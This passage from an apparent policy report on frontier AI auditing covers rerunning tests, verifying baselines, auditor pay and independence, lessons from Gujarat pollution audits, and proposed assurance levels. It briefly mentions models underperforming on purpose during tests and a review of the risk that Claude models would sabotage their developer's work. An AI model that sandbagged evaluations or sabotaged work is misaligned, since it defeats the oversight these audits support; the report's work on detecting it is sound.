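or about 1.2%. Only fresh choices count towards the pattern. A developer that keeps one baseline for four reports has made a single choice, and keeping it is what a regulator should want.

### Rerunning the tests

An auditor can rarely repeat every test. If a developer ran 40 tests and misreported four, rerunning five at random gives a 43% chance of including at least one of the four, and rerunning ten gives a 70% chance. The auditor can do better by starting with the results closest to a reporting trigger, because a developer gains by misreporting those. The sample should still include a few random picks so that the developer can't predict which tests will be rerun.

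When the baseline is a rate of progress, the auditor should look most closely at the model at the boundary between the baseline period and the current period, because its score affects both rates. Suppose that a company's models went from 120 to 136 points in the baseline year and from 136 to 168 in the year after. The pace doubled, from 16 points a year to 32. If the company had worked harder to get a good score from the middle model and reported 138, the baseline would be 18, the current pace 30 and the ratio 1.67. With a score of 134, the ratio would be 2.43. The auditor should test that model with the same effort as the newest one.

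Effort in testing matters because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends testing versions without safeguards to assess the worst case, and letting auditors decide how to draw out a model's abilities. Auditors may also need to look inside the model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

The auditor must also confirm that the model under test is the one the company uses. Outside evaluators report that providers with busy servers have replaced a model with a weaker or compressed version without notice. This can lower a safety score even if nobody intends it to. Auditors can check a model's identity from statistical patterns in its answers.

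### Records, colleagues and refusals

Comparing with outside data is easy because the ECI is public, but a gap doesn't prove bias. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher than the company's own, perhaps only because METR used data from unreleased models. The same gap shows why the sixth step matters. A developer has many models at once, some used only by its staff, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-behaved product and misses a riskier one. Leaving a model out of the baseline can change the trend even if every remaining score is accurate.

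Compute records can reveal a missing model, because a large training run uses computing power that the company must otherwise account for. But tracking all of a company's computation is technically difficult, and auditors with limited access will mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

The change log is much easier to check. An auditor who compared the two texts would have caught the new baseline in Anthropic's "minor clarification" of April 2026.

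Interviews can reveal what the documents leave out, such as who objected to the baseline and why. They can also show whether anyone pressured safety staff to narrow a test or approve a release early. The auditor should choose whom to interview and ask several people the same questions separately, since one employee's account could reflect a grievance or a faulty memory.

If a developer refuses some of this access without justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards in finance allow. Applied to a baseline, this could mean that a developer that withholds its scores for a disputed period has to accept the strictest defensible baseline for that period. The developer could still keep the scores secret, but would no longer benefit from doing so.

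### What outside reviewers have been able to verify

No published review has covered all eight steps. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage its work. METR examined the company's method, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this among the first reviews to reach the lowest of its proposed levels of assurance.

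METR also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and extrapolated the trend in OpenAI's models to judge what might come next. METR could test the model itself, but its forecast relied partly on private statements from OpenAI about its plans and expectations, which METR had to take on trust. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, reviewers saw earlier drafts of the risk assessment and recommended changes, so they had some influence before OpenAI settled its conclusions.

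As of January 2026, the deepest of these arrangements combined ordinary API access with a few internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without safeguards, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days. This is enough for parts of the third and fourth steps, but not to reconstruct when a company chose its baseline.

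METR went further in its work at Anthropic later in 2026. A compliance auditor would have passed the company's August statement that the acceleration was below a factor of 2, because it was true. METR recalculated the figure as 1.97, which let readers see how narrow the margin was.

In October METR could also test whether extra chips explained the speed-up, but even with full access it could not have observed the pace of research without AI. Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking much of METR's reasoning.

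A reviewer with full access can at least judge whether such redactions are fair. METR did this for an earlier Anthropic document after reading the unredacted version, and Anthropic's current policy asks every external reviewer to do the same.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors respond to incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting factories had needed a yearly audit from a certified firm, which each factory hired and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

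The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were eligible for audits by private firms. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the old one. They changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. That was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
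3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. In that sample, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, which leaves about 6%.

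Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same auditors reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose and paid them, so the new system did more than attract honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

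Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries. Around 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year, with similar shares under both systems.

### Auditors that developers choose and pay

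Illinois requires each large developer to hire its own auditor. Anthropic chooses its external reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and the White House accord also leaves the choice to the companies. These schemes forbid or discourage conflicts of interest. Gujarat's old system did too, but false reporting was still widespread. Its auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit team could take at most 15 factories a year, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

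The Cato Institute sees it as a strength of the accord that companies may choose any auditor, without government licensing. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports that view. Licensed auditors there misreported anyway, so a licence isn't sufficient. But the package of measures that worked took the choice of auditor away from the factory, and Cato wants to preserve that choice.

A low price can be an early sign that auditors are skipping tests. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than it cost most auditors to take the required samples, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them. If firms begin selling Illinois audits for less than the cost of rerunning a few tests, officials should ask those firms which tests they ran.

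Central payment would be affordable. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. A levy of $1 million would be small even for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer. The proposal also lists insurers and regulators' funds as possible payers. It doesn't recommend one, but urges progress by the end of 2026, before it becomes established practice for companies to pay their own auditors.

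AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Today they get access to the next model largely through the developer's goodwill. Paying them from a public fund would leave them under pressure from the developer unless the law also guaranteed access regardless of what they found.

The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Rules for financial auditors often treat independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with six equal clients gets about 17% from each. It would need other work to stay under the limit, but that work can also threaten its independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from advising it, and failed to stop one of the largest frauds in American business.

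Back-checks transfer well to anything a second auditor can measure again, including test scores, release dates and compute. They work less well for the central question of an adequacy audit, whether the baseline is defensible, because that is a judgment with no true value to measure. Officials could give the same file to two auditors and see whether they agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence than a second pollution sample, since both auditors might share the industry's assumptions, but frequent disagreement would show that the results depend on who does the audit.

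The Gujarat evidence also shows that truthful audits change behaviour when they have consequences. Under the three states' laws, any effect of an honest finding that a baseline is lenient would come mostly from publicity.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state how much confidence each audit can support, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several of its co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The cost estimates come from the paper and are very uncertain. The last column applies the levels to a baseline.

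| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What it could show about a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several versions of a model and some documents | $300,000–$600,000 | The published arithmetic is right and has no glaring gaps |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, decision records, interviews and a partial view of the model's workings | $1 million or more | The baseline came before the result, and sampled tests can be repeated |
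| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | No large model or training run is missing from the trend |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | The same, even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described the two higher levels as not yet feasible. Auditors at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value. Auditors at AAL-2 can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results but would probably miss a long-running effort to conceal something.

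An assurance level indicates how sure an auditor is of an answer, regardless of the question. An AAL-4 audit could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company had followed a worthless threshold. Officials might learn more, at a fraction of the price, from an adequacy audit at a much lower level that recomputed one published result under six baselines. Since several of the eight steps need mostly documents and public data, a state with a limited budget should broaden what the audit examines before paying for deeper access.

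Audit findings also go out of date. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions a conclusion depends on and withdraw the conclusion when those conditions change. An audit of a baseline should no longer be valid once the method or comparison period changes or the old model is retested.

### Keeping secrets from both sides

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private, since details of training could help competitors and biological tests could help criminals. Other industries protect sensitive material by letting auditors read documents on company premises, issuing them monitored computers, or giving the most sensitive material to a small separate team.

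Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, and a high or low score will then mean little. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on this material without the auditor's consent. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

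Much of what the public needs to know about a baseline isn't sensitive. An auditor could announce that a report would have been due under four of six defensible baselines, and name the six, without revealing any scores. The auditor's full findings could go to the board and, where the law provides for it, to the regulator. If the company writes the public summary itself, the auditor should attest that it is fair.

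### A few hundred specialists

In January 2026, the specialised organisations that assess frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

Whether there are enough specialists depends on how deep the audits go. If an audit takes eight people four months, auditing ten developers once a year would need about 27 full-time staff, which the field could supply. Keeping a permanent team of 20 inside each developer would need 200, perhaps most of the specialists there are.

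Independence rules further shrink the pool of qualified auditors. Illinois requires both expertise and freedom from financial conflicts, but many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies or recently worked for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. It also suggests training academic researchers, who often already have the technical skills.

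A shortage of qualified evaluators can become an excuse for not using one. Under the EU Code, a signatory that can't find one may go without, which gives it little reason to search hard. A public list of qualified evaluators with time available would make it easy to check whether the signatory could have found one. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest developers for fear of lawsuits they couldn't afford. Legal protection for work done in good faith would help, provided it doesn't free both the auditor and the developer from responsibility for the same harm.

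An accounting firm could confirm dates, compare versions of a framework and trace compute records without help from AI specialists, much as it checks other company documents. The specialists, who are scarce, could then rerun the tests whose results fell closest to a trigger.
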